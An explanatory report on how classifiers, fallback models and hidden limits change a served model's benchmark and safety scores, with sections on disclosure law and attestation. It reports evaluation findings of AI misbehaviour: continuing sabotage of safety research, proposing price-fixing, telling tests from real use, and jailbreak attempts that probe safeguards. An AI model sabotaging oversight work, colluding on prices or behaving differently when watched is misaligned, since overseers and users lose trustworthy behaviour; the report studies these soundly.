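- **Open weights** let the tester run the model without the provider's software. If the local copy shows the same bias, the bias is probably in the weights. If it does not, the provider is running something different, which could be altered weights, hidden instructions or steering.
- **Log probabilities**, combined with open weights, can show the shape of a change. Suppose a provider subtracts 2 from A's logit. A's log probability falls by 1.14, while those of B and C both rise by 0.86. The equal rise for every token except A suggests a deliberate adjustment to one token, since retraining would normally shift different tokens by different amounts.
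- **Timing** can expose methods that need extra computation, such as *SecDecoding*, which runs two additional models. But subtracting a fixed number from a logit takes almost no time, and a busy server can also cause delays.
- **Privileged access** to the provider's code, settings and logs can settle the question directly, if the auditor can confirm that they match what customers receive. Attestation, in which hardware vouches for the software it is running, is one way to do that.

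## Mythos 5 and Fable 5: one model evaluated with and without safeguards

Outside testers can rarely run the same model with and without a provider's safeguards, but Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports some scores for both versions of one model (Anthropic, 2026). The card generally uses the name Mythos 5 for tests of the model without safeguards. Fable 5 is the public version, in which classifiers check each request and Claude Opus 4.8 can take over. Even approved Mythos 5 customers use a model with some safeguards, because Anthropic lifts them only in some areas.

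### The paired scores

Most benchmarks in the card have a score for only one version. The table shows four with scores for both, and includes Opus 4.8 for comparison. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | Mythos 5 (bare) | Fable 5 (served) | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in real software projects | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | The same, with larger and harder problems | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
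| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a computer through its screen | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete coding tasks from a command line | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On the first three benchmarks, the safeguards made almost no difference. The 0.3-point drop on SWE-bench Pro is about what we would expect if Opus 4.8 had handled 3% of the trials, though chance could easily produce a gap that small. On Terminal-Bench, however, Fable's classifiers interrupted 20.9% of the trials, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of each one.

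Cybersecurity tests triggered the classifiers almost every time. ExploitBench measures how many steps, up to 16, a model completes in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Without safeguards, the model completed 10.44 steps on average, or 10.75 when the test software urged it to keep going. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns.

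Anthropic published no ExploitBench score for Fable 5. It reasoned that the classifiers fire so consistently on cybersecurity tests that Fable must perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The flags alone do not establish this, because Opus 4.8 could build on whatever Fable had done in the first 27 turns. However, the cybersecurity evaluations Anthropic ran for its launch post support the conclusion. In those, Fable stopped when flagged instead of passing the work to Opus 4.8, and it made no progress. Depending on what happens after a flag, the same weights can look like the strongest model on a cybersecurity test, like Opus 4.8, or like a model with no ability at all.

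ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Mythos 5 scored 84–93%, depending on how many attempts it had, and Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%. Anthropic gave no separate result for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of task. Fable 5's users therefore could not fully use the ability measured by Mythos 5's score.

### A score made by two models

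When a second model finishes some of the trials, the served score is a weighted average:

$$S_{\text{served}}=(1-f)\,S_{\text{unflagged}}+f\,S_{\text{flagged}}$$

$f$ is the share of trials that the classifiers flag, and the other two terms are the average scores on unflagged and flagged trials. On Terminal-Bench, $f$ is 0.209 and the served score is 84.3. Anthropic did not publish the two averages, so the following calculations are illustrations, not measurements.

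If the unflagged trials averaged 88, the same as the bare model's overall average, they would contribute 0.791 × 88 = 69.6 points to the total. The flagged trials would have to contribute the other 14.7, which requires an average of about 70. That is surprisingly low, since Opus 4.8 scores 82.7 alone on the whole benchmark. If Opus 4.8 had matched that score on the flagged trials, Fable would have scored 86.9.

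One possible reason is that Opus 4.8 took over in the middle of a task, with files and a plan it had not produced, and may have done worse than it would have from a fresh start. Another is that the classifiers flagged harder tasks, on which Opus 4.8 would have done badly anyway. The table gives an example of each, and both examples are consistent with all three published averages.

| Hypothetical score | Flagged tasks are no harder | Flagged tasks are harder |
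|---|---|---|
| Bare model on unflagged tasks | 88 | 91.4 |
| Bare model on flagged tasks | 88 | 75 |
| Opus 4.8 on flagged tasks, working alone | 82.7 | 57.3 |
| Fable 5 on flagged tasks, with Opus 4.8 finishing | 70.3 | 57.3 |
| Points lost because of the switch | 12.4 | 0 |

In both examples, Fable scores 17.7 points lower on the flagged trials than the model would without safeguards. This figure doesn't depend on how hard the flagged tasks are. If the two versions perform equally well on unflagged trials, the flagged 20.9% must account for the whole 3.7-point gap, and 3.7 divided by 0.209 is 17.7.

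Chance may explain part of the gap. If each version ran 445 trials, as Anthropic reports for Mythos 5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of up to 2.3 points. Anthropic could distinguish between the other two explanations by comparing Fable's flagged trials with Opus 4.8's results on the same tasks.

### How independent benchmarkers counted flagged requests

Independent evaluators had to decide how to handle requests that Fable 5 did not answer. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that most of them used the API, which refused such requests by default. Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 automatically but recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Evaluators therefore had to search the logs to find out which model had produced each answer.

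The choice of scoring rule can change a model's rank. Take the Terminal-Bench figures again, and suppose as before that the unflagged trials scored 88:

- An evaluator who counts every flagged trial as a failure gets 69.6, about 13 points below Opus 4.8.
- One who lets Opus 4.8 finish gets 84.3, slightly above Opus 4.8 alone.
- One who leaves out the flagged trials gets 88, the bare model's score.

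The first result describes what a developer gets without fallback, and the second describes what a Claude Code user gets. The third estimates the model's ability on tasks the classifiers don't flag, but it will overstate the model's ability on the whole benchmark if the flagged tasks are harder.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, used the second rule. According to *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, it listed Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8" at the top of its Intelligence Index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. Readers can see from the label that the score belongs to two models, but not how much each contributed.

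Evaluators also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and Fable's answers for 30 days. This matters to benchmark owners who keep their test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Anthropic says it does not use this data for training, but the owners cannot verify that.

### Why a hidden intervention does more damage

A marked fallback complicates a benchmark, but the evaluator can count the flags, separate the flagged trials and report the score in more than one way. When the intervention is hidden, as with the original limits on Fable 5's help with AI development, the evaluator sees only the total score. A total of 80 could come from a model that scores 80 throughout, or from one that scores 88 on four-fifths of the trials and 48 on the rest, where a hidden safeguard weakened it.

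Hidden limits on one subject also distort comparisons between subjects. If they apply only to AI development, a model's other scores stay accurate, and readers would conclude that the model is weak at AI research.

It would be hard to tell from scores alone whether a model had been deliberately limited, as one of Anthropic's own tests shows. The task was to make a small language model train faster. Mythos 5 achieved an average speed-up of about 70 times and Opus 4.8 about 33 times, even though the older Opus 4.7 had reached 51. Anthropic read the records of Opus 4.8's attempts and found that it usually stopped after one round of further improvements and judged the result good enough.

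Anthropic also found that its earlier results had depended on which processor each run used. When it repeated the test on fixed hardware, the score of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, rose from 42 to 61. If a developer can misjudge its own model by this much without any hidden safeguard, an outsider is unlikely to be able to tell whether a hidden safeguard caused a low score.

### Behaviour with and without safeguards

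Anthropic's main alignment test for this model is an automated audit. An investigator model invents situations, plays the users and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model scores the result. Anthropic ran about 2,900 investigations of Mythos 5 without safeguards, using about 1,450 scenarios and two investigator models. The investigations covered misuse, deception, reckless actions and much else.

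Anthropic then ran a lighter audit with the safeguards on, conducting about 440 investigations each of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. It used one investigator, allowed it at most 50 actions, and included only scenarios meant to elicit misuse. More than half of Fable's transcripts fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 or other recent models.

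That result is useful evidence about whether the public product helps people do harm, but much weaker evidence about the model's character. When a transcript contains nothing harmful, Fable may have declined, or a classifier may have intervened and Opus 4.8 declined instead. The two audits also used different scenarios and limits, so the difference between their scores does not measure the effect of the safeguards.

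Standing instructions, as well as classifiers, can change a served model's behaviour. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the bare model responded appropriately 54% of the time. Fable 5 on the API, with its classifiers on, did so 58% of the time, a difference well within the 14-point margin of error. With the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its claude.ai app, Fable 5 reached 96%. A developer who builds on the API without similar instructions would therefore be offering a product much closer to the bare model than to the app.

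The app also refused slightly more harmless requests on sensitive subjects, 0.49% compared with 0.01% for Fable on the API.

### Which version answers which question

An evaluator needs to test a model without safeguards to judge how dangerous its abilities are. Safeguards can fail, some customers have permission to work without them, and someone might steal the weights. Anthropic writes that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities. A low score for Fable 5 would not show that this risk is low.

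Testing a model without its safeguards can still understate its capabilities, because the model has been trained to refuse some requests. Evaluators therefore sometimes test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This version is a good guide to what the model could do, but its weights differ from the released model's, so it is a poor guide to how the released model behaves.

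An evaluator who wants to know what the public is exposed to, or what a customer is paying for, needs to test the served version. On the hard questions in BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Fable 5 sent most biology questions to Opus 4.8 at launch, so a biologist using Fable should have expected a result closer to 40%.

Testing the safeguards requires tasks that the model could do without them, because failure on a task beyond its ability gives no information about the classifier. Anthropic chose simple cybersecurity tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. Its automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its normal safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. Since weaker models could do these tasks, Fable 5's low rate reflects its safeguards and not a lack of skill.

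The behaviour users see cannot, on its own, establish what the underlying model tends to do without safeguards. Anthropic says Fable's behaviour is generally "a mixture of the behavior of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8", and it examined Mythos 5 separately when looking for new risks.

Bad behaviour in the served version can still be evidence about the underlying model. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had Fable 5 compete against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at running vending machines. Only Fable proposed fixing prices, after describing price-fixing as unethical and illegal. This is concerning, especially because selling snacks should rarely trigger a biology or cybersecurity classifier. Good behaviour would have been weaker evidence about the model, because safeguards can also produce it.

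Testing the model without safeguards does not fully settle the question either, because a model that can recognise a test might behave better during it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Mythos 5 could tell real usage data from an artificial copy 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How outside evaluators got access

Anthropic gave UK AISI early versions of Mythos 5 for cybersecurity tests, the final safeguards of Fable 5 for attempts to break them, and a pre-release version of Mythos 5, with its full reasoning visible, for alignment tests.

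The tests of the two versions measured different things. In the cybersecurity tests, the model without safeguards took over a small simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. Specialists testing Fable's safeguards got some harmful answers within hours and parts of longer tasks about two days later.

In the alignment tests, Mythos 5 never sabotaged safety research on its own initiative. When UK AISI placed the model partway through a task in which sabotage was already under way, it actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 1% or 2% for three earlier models. UK AISI cautions that such situations may never arise in normal use. An outside tester of Fable 5 would also have had to check which model was continuing the sabotage.

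METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 through an API to judge whether it could automate AI research. METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks and received some further information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and the tests were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its ability. METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Even with access to this version, METR said it would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer to make a more confident assessment.

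The largest outside test of the safeguards mostly used a different model. In a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan, participants made about 100,000 attempts to get past similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. A private competition on Fable 5 received only 2,000 attempts. Neither competition produced a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warns that the two systems are not identical, because each model needs its own probe. Participants also had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks.

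All these evaluators depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic published their findings in its own system card. The company says it gives outside evaluators model versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. It does this under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its way of complying with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

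### What changed in the later system cards

In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share the same weights. In the new card, "Fable" does not always mean the model with its classifiers on. The June tests of harmful requests ran Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback active. For the equivalent September tests, Anthropic turned off the additional production safeguards for both versions. Where the new card distinguishes them, "Mythos 5.1" means the model on the API without standing instructions, and "Fable 5.1" means the same model with the claude.ai instructions. A reader who compared Fable's June and September scores could mistake the change in test conditions for a change in the model.

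On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new set of 66 tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Opus 5, a newer model in the Opus line, scored 52.3%. The 5.1-point gap between Mythos and Fable is larger than in June, but Anthropic does not give the share of trials that fell back, so readers cannot repeat the earlier calculation.

ProgramBench results are now reported under the Fable name, with 87.6% for Fable 5.1 and 86.3% for Fable 5. In June, Anthropic left Fable 5 out, saying that its classifiers blocked such tasks. It is unclear from the ProgramBench section whether the classifiers were on for the new results, or whether another model finished any of the work.

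The September card also has a better test of how fallback affects behaviour. Anthropic ran about 720 investigations per model with safeguards on. Fable 5.1 had all its classifiers and could fall back to another model. Mythos 5.1 had all of them except the cybersecurity ones, and a classifier flag could stop it but not switch to another model. Fallback made several of Fable's alignment scores slightly worse, because the model that took over was less well aligned. Anthropic points out that the replacement is also less able to give dangerous help. Fallback can therefore reduce the harm a user could do while making misbehaviour slightly more frequent.

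Anthropic also narrowed some safeguards. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers blocked at launch, but still not in compiled programs. It also blocks less work on defensive security. A served score can rise after a change like this even if the model has not improved, so it needs a date as well as a model name. In June, Anthropic similarly described its Fable 5 safety results as a snapshot of that month's settings.

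More outsiders may now be able to compare the two versions. In June, Mythos 5 was open only to a small group of partners. By November, when version 5.2 was released, Anthropic was inviting organisations to apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These programmes are for people with practical uses in those fields, so independent evaluators are not guaranteed access. METR assessed the new Mythos, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November system card.

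### Does speculative decoding change safety results?

Providers also speed up answers with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the main model checks them. If the small model has weaker safety training, some of its unsafe output might pass the check. An evaluation of the main model alone would then miss a risk in the served version.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this on three pairs of small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each main model answered the same prompts with and without a drafter. The prompts included harmful requests, questions that test for social bias, and general knowledge questions. With strict checking, 90.7% of 2,859 pairs of answers were identical, character for character. Only 10 pairs differed in a way that changed the safety score.

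Kadadekar also tested a drafter trained to prefer harmful answers. Across 4,006 samples, the output was exactly the same as with a normal drafter. At temperature 0, under strict checking, the main model accepts a drafted token only if it would have produced that token itself, so a bad drafter wastes time but doesn't change the text. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the first test to rounding, which can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens.

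A looser checking rule, which accepts drafted tokens that are merely plausible, also produced no significant change in safety. But the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 7 to 8 percentage points for any one pair of models. It never ran its 70-billion-parameter model without the drafter, so the results for that model cannot show whether drafting changed anything.

The results do not cover the higher temperatures at which most chatbots run. Strict checking should be safe there too, because it provably preserves the main model's probabilities. The looser rule does not guarantee this, and a drafter's tendencies could affect the answer more at higher temperatures.

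## What providers must disclose, what they promise, and what could be verified

Evaluators could estimate how much the classifiers lowered Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench because Anthropic published the share of trials the classifiers interrupted. People disagree about how much a provider should reveal, partly because "disclosing a safeguard" can mean four things. The table applies each meaning to Fable 5's safeguards on the day of its release.

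| What a provider can disclose | Hidden limits on AI development | Visible cybersecurity and biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: it uses this kind of intervention | Yes, in the system card | Yes |
| Topics: what sets the intervention off | Yes, with examples | Yes |
| Notice: the intervention affected this answer | No | Yes |
| Exact rules: thresholds, wording and strength | No, only examples of methods | No, only an outline |

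The provider disclosed in the system card that the hidden limits existed and roughly what they covered, but users could not tell whether the limits had affected a given answer. The dispute over secrecy in June 2026 was therefore mainly about whether users should be told when this happened.

### The argument for leaving out the notice

Anthropic explained its choice in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

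1. A notice tells people whether their request set off the safeguard, so repeated attempts reveal where its boundary lies.
2. A safeguard with a boundary that people can find must withstand deliberate attempts to get around it, and building one takes time.
3. A provider that doesn't want to wait can make a visible safeguard broader, but it will then catch more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrow from the start.
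4. Users are better off with a quick release and few false positives than with a delay or a broad safeguard.

The first premise is true, and the effect can be large. A notice lets a tester see from one request whether the safeguard reacts. Otherwise, the tester has to compare success rates, which can take well over a hundred attempts.

Hiding the notice also makes the safeguard harder for honest users to detect. A developer who wants to know whether a disappointing answer reflects a hard problem or a safeguard needs as many answers as an adversary does, and a version of the model without the limits for comparison. A large laboratory can get these much more easily than a student can. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was mainly worried about foreign adversaries. Those adversaries may have large laboratories, in which case hiding the notice gives the least protection against the people it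 was mainly meant to stop.

Anthropic's reversal weakens the second premise. A day after the release, it promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week". Anthropic could evidently have offered a visible version, even if it was less precise than the company wanted. Interconnects estimates that Anthropic had already held the model back for more than two months after training it, so another week would have added little to the wait. Needing more time could justify a short delay, but it is a poor reason for hiding notices indefinitely.

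The third premise is plausible. If people can find the boundary, a provider has reason to place it well outside the area it wants to protect. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claim that hidden safeguards produce "very few false positives". Its estimate that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic does not separate correct flags from mistaken ones. Hiding the notice also deprives Anthropic of evidence about false positives, because users who don't know they were flagged cannot report the mistake.

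The fourth premise depends on what a false positive costs as well as how many there are. If $n$ is the number of false positives and $c$ is the average cost of one to the user, hiding the notice is better for honest users only if

$$\frac{c_{\text{hidden}}}{c_{\text{visible}}}<\frac{n_{\text{visible}}}{n_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the visible safeguard produces ten times as many false positives as the hidden one, and each takes the user ten minutes to switch to another tool. The hidden safeguard is then better only if each of its false positives wastes less than 100 minutes. A developer who spends a working day looking for a fault in the wrong place loses about 480 minutes. A hidden false positive will often waste much more time than a visible one, because the user keeps building on the weakened answer.

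A severe enough danger could outweigh these drawbacks. But Anthropic used visible safeguards for biological weapons, whose potential harm is clearer than that of faster AI development. Anthropic could explain the different treatment in June by saying that it had spent years building classifiers for weapons and had no equally mature ones for AI research, but that would not show that the new safeguards had to be hidden.

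### What users and evaluators need to know

Critics objected to the missing notice for several reasons, and each reason calls for a different amount of disclosure.

Goldman reports that critics expected a tool to do what they asked or tell them it wouldn't. Only a notice on the affected answer meets this expectation, because a user who knows that the limits exist, and even which topics they cover, still can't tell whether to trust the code they were given.

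Users also need a notice so that they can respond when a harmless request triggers a safeguard. A researcher who gets one can ask for an exemption, reword the request or use another company's model. Naming the topic, such as "frontier AI development", also helps because the researcher then knows what to contest, but disclosing the exact threshold would add little.

WinBuzzer (2026) reports the objection that hidden degradation could also distort evaluations, although it wrongly describes the limits as a defence against distillation. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he "cannot trust the best AI model in the world" for his own work on building models. Evaluators might not need immediate notice, so a provider could tell each customer at the end of the month how many requests its safeguards had changed. Someone probing the safeguard would get much less feedback this way, and evaluators would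 still learn that a score was unreliable. However, the notice would come too late for someone who had already used a weakened answer.

A provider can answer all of these objections without publishing its exact rules. Those rules would help people who want to avoid the safeguard far more than they would help ordinary users, so the argument about probing is strongest here. Similarly, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment usually tells the customer that the payment failed without explaining its fraud checks. In many countries, a bank that reports a customer to the authorities must also keep the report secret from the customer, but it still doesn't show the customer a false balance.

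A provider that reveals it has hidden limits, without saying when they apply, also causes the general suspicion that Mowshowitz described. Keeping the whole policy secret would avoid this until someone found out, but evaluators would have no warning. Adding notices is the better remedy.

### What European law requires

The main EU and US rules each cover part of the problem, but none expressly requires a provider to tell a user that it has deliberately weakened an answer.

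| Rule | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 17 | Hosting services must give reasons for restricting a user's content or account | February 2024 |
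| DSA, Article 27 | Online platforms must explain how they recommend content | February 2024 |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce systemic risks | January 2027 for ChatGPT |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, section 5 | Companies must not deceive customers | Long in force |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers must publish safety frameworks and reports | January 2026 |

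#### The AI Act

The first duty in Article 50 is only to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe as disclosing the system's "artificial, non-human nature". The provider can usually do this with one prominent notice before the first interaction, but not through documentation alone. A paragraph in a 319-page system card would therefore not meet this duty, but the duty does not cover safeguards that change an answer.

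The marking duty does affect how providers generate text. According to the guidelines, a provider can mark text while generating it, for example with a watermark, or add the mark afterwards. Source code and very short outputs, such as single words, are exempt. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems they had already released. A mark shows that text is AI-generated, but not whether a classifier, a hidden instruction or a steering vector changed it.

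Besides marking, the guidelines require a means of detection for people who may encounter the text. This is hard to reconcile with a detector open only to selected organisations, as Anthropic's was during its private preview. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A separate code of practice on marking is voluntary, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. Breaches of Article 50 itself can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

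Another part of the AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for businesses that build on them. This could cover a permanent restriction on a subject. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a limit that the serving system, rather than the model itself, applies to a few requests.

European law can encourage providers to intervene in a model's output without requiring them to tell users. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has taken reasonable precautions. The regulation's suggested precautions include refusal training, output controls, filters and guardrails that act while the system is running. The passage that lists them contains no request that providers tell users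 when one of these measures acts.

Regulators can learn much more than users can. The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep records. The office can also appoint outside experts. An investigation could therefore uncover the exact rules of a steering policy, but users would learn them only if the AI Office or the company published them.

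The AI Act also bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Camargo points out that steering may have a tiny effect on each person but a large total effect across millions. It is unclear how the ban would apply to small harms spread across so many people, and Camargo does not argue that hidden steering automatically violates it.

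#### The Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the DSA requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions on information that users provided (text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). This resembles the kind of notice that critics wanted, but the duty does not naturally apply to a weakened chatbot answer, because the provider's system produced that text. Article 17 might apply if a provider removed a custom chatbot that a user had built and shared, or suspended an account because of what the user had uploaded, provided that the service counted as hosting.

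Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Choosing the next token is not a recommendation in this sense, and the Commission's AI Act guidelines treat recommender systems as generally separate from systems that converse with people. Camargo proposes a future rule, modelled on the DSA, that would require providers to disclose any steering that systematically favours particular companies, arguments or viewpoints.

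On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing risks to elections, minors and public security. The duties do not include Article 27, which applies to online platforms.

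It is not settled how far the new duties apply to ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. If so, OpenAI might have to examine how steering or hidden instructions affect answers to political questions.

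The designation also subjects ChatGPT to independent audits and gives vetted researchers a right to request data for studying systemic risks. These measures could reveal that an intervention exists and which topics it affects, but they would not add a notice to individual answers.

#### Consumer protection

The closest European rule may be one in EU consumer law that predates chatbots. According to the European Commission, it prohibits misleading actions and omissions about a product's main characteristics. A subscriber who pays for a company's strongest model could argue that secretly weakening its answers conceals such a characteristic. But the rule protects consumers, and the hidden limits on Fable 5 were aimed at organisations building AI models, so many of those affected would have had to rely on their contracts or other laws.

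### What US law requires

Section 5 of the FTC Act is similar. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions. A misleading headline can be deceptive even if the fine print corrects it. The FTC has used the law to protect small businesses as well as households.

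Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 shows how hard this test can be to apply. In it, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, but it described an exception, the hidden limits, only in the system card. A regulator would have to decide whether a reasonable customer would have found that description and whether the exception was important. The limits made no difference to most customers, but they could have deterred a company training its own models from buying Fable 5.

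The law is clearer when someone pays for influence. Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain hotel in 30% of relevant answers, and the hotel pays the provider to raise this to 45% through logit steering. Camargo calls this "Probability Placement" and compares it to a paid endorsement, which should be disclosed under FTC guidance. But there is no separate advertisement to label, because the assistant sometimes recommended the hotel anyway. The same problem could arise in Europe, where OpenAI will have to publish a repository of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. A 15-point increase in how often the assistant recommends a hotel would be hard to record in such a repository.

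California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that gives the model's intended uses, general restrictions on its use and a summary of the risk assessments. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can leave out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

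These reports may reveal that a safeguard exists and which subjects it covers, but SB 53 does not require a notice when the safeguard acts. The law's definition of catastrophic risk mainly covers mass casualties and very large financial losses from weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by AI, or loss of control. It does not include helping a competitor train a model faster. So a developer that concealed limits on AI research would not obviously break the law unless it also made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or failed to follow its own framework.

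### What providers promise about weakened answers

The providers' own rules for their models are stricter than these laws. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, directs the model to be open about declining a task and treats giving a watered-down result while pretending otherwise as a form of dishonesty. Claude does not have to explain why it is declining. But it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, even when a business that uses Claude in its product restricts the subjects it can discuss.

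OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, also starts with a general rule on honesty. Under the 2025 text, the model should not mislead users by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Explicit instructions from OpenAI, a developer or the user can override this default, and the model can still keep a developer's instructions confidential. Unless overridden, the rule would prohibit presenting a deliberately weak answer as a full attempt, because the user would want to know that the model was holding back.

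Both documents govern the model, which leaves a gap when the serving system weakens the answer. The three methods that Anthropic named in June would have tested this gap in different ways:

- Prompt modification gives the model an instruction that it can read. If that instruction asked Claude to give only vague help and not mention it, Claude would have to choose between the instruction and the constitution.
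- A steering vector changes the model's internal values while it computes. Claude might give a worse answer without choosing to, so a rule about what Claude should choose would not prevent it.
- Extra weights from fine-tuning change the model itself for selected requests. Anthropic could apply its constitution when training them, but training a model to hide a weakness would contradict what the constitution asks of Claude.

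The user gets a weakened answer in all three cases, and honesty rules that cover only the model are of little use to someone who sees only the output of the whole system. Anthropic came close to extending its standard beyond the model in its June apology, as quoted by Willison: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." However, this was a social media statement about Fable 5, not a permanent commitment covering every model and method.

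### How attestation would work

A written promise still leaves users to trust that the provider is keeping it. Camargo proposes a technical check called attestation, in which hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program and measures what has been loaded into it. Camargo writes the record as

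$$R=\operatorname{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta),\,H(I),\,H(S),\,H(C),\,t\big)$$

The hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. The record contains fingerprints of the model's weights ($\theta$), the steering policy ($I$), the sampler's settings ($S$) and the serving code ($C$), along with the time ($t$). The hardware signs the record with a secret key ($K$) so others can check that the record is genuine.

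The provider would also record every change to the policy in a signed log that it cannot secretly edit. Suppose an auditor examines a steering policy in March and notes its fingerprint. If the fingerprint in the June record is different, the policy has changed, and the log should contain a dated entry. Anyone could compare the fingerprints without seeing the policy, but an authorised auditor would have to read the new version to find out whether the change fixed a spelling mistake or introduced a political bias.

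This would help outside testers, who, as Camargo pointed out, cannot tell from answers alone whether the model or the software around it caused a bias. Auditors could examine the weights and the steering policy separately, then check that the service was running both. A log that covered routing could also have helped Anthropic in August 2025, when it did not at first connect a rise in complaints about Claude with a traffic change made the same day.

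### What attestation would leave open

A valid signature does not make a policy fair, safe or legal, and Camargo acknowledges that people still have to judge the policy itself. If Anthropic had declared its original limits on Fable 5 as part of an attested policy, every fingerprint could have matched, confirming that the limits were running as designed, while users continued to receive weakened answers without notice.

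The record would also be the same whether or not the policy affected a particular request, because the fingerprint covers the whole set of rules. To notify users, the attested code would need a rule that labels each affected answer. Auditors could then confirm that the rule was there.

Camargo's formula does not tie the signed record to any question or answer. The record could show that an approved system was running at noon without proving that that system answered a request sent at noon. A dishonest provider could keep the approved system running and send some users' requests to another. To prevent this, the hardware could sign a fingerprint of each exchange, or the user's device could encrypt the request so that only the attested system could read it.

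The four fingerprints may not cover everything that shapes an answer, so Camargo also suggests a longer list that includes hidden instructions, the document retrieval system, and changes to the model's internal values. A complete list would need to cover classifiers, fallback and routing too. Attestation could still miss accidental faults. For example, an attestation could have accurately identified the software behind Claude's top-k error in 2025 without revealing that the software was faulty.

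### How far confidential computing has come

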